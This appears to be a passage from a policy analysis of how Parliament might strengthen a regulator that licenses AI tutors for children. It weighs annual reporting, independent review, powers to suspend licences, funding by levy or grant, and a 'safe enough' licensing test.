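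Published reasons cover one case at a time, so Parliament could also require an annual report: "By 31 March each year, the Office must report how many licences it granted, refused or restricted on safety grounds." This would make it easier to spot a regulator that never acted, which was difficult under the biodiversity and growth duties because no one collected regular reports. Reporting would take staff time, and the figures might mislead. An Office that refused no licences could be lax or could have received only good applications. It might also feel pressure to refuse a few just to have refusals to report.

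So far the Office would be describing its own work, but an outside reviewer could examine a sample of its decisions each year and check whether the evidence supported them. AISI has the skills, but it is part of a government department, so using it would give ministers a way to influence an independent regulator. An auditor who reports to Parliament would be more independent but would have to hire AI specialists, and a private testing company might have the developer as a client. A review before each decision would delay every licence, but a later review might not find a mistake until children had used the tutor for months.

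The first four additions don't help if the Office finds a danger it has no power to deal with, which was the Public Law Project's objection to the 2023 duty. Parliament could let the Office demand test results from the model's developer and suspend a licence for up to 90 days. UK Finance suggested a broader "handbrake" to let the government temporarily halt an AI use that met extreme risk criteria. It wanted clear criteria, time limits, and consultation with regulators and the public. Ministers could use such a power across several sectors at once, but giving it to them would reduce regulators' independence. Either version would create more uncertainty for companies, and a mistaken suspension would leave children without lessons. The Office also couldn't easily force a foreign developer to provide test results, though it could refuse to license tutors built on that developer's model.

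Finally, the Office needs money for people who can read the test results. Officials in Meers's experiment expected a duty to work better when funding came with it. A levy on tutoring companies would provide a steady income but make the Office depend on the firms it regulates. Ministers could cut a government grant after a decision they disliked. If Parliament reserved the money for AI, the Office couldn't move it to a more urgent problem. The funding should also come before the new powers, because recruiting the specialists needed to use those powers well would take several months.

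Even with all six additions, the Office could license a tutor that had done badly in safety tests. To prevent that, Parliament would have to require the Office to be satisfied that a tutor was safe enough before licensing it. The Office would then need to decide what "safe enough" meant for a child talking to a machine, and it would probably begin with a broad principle.
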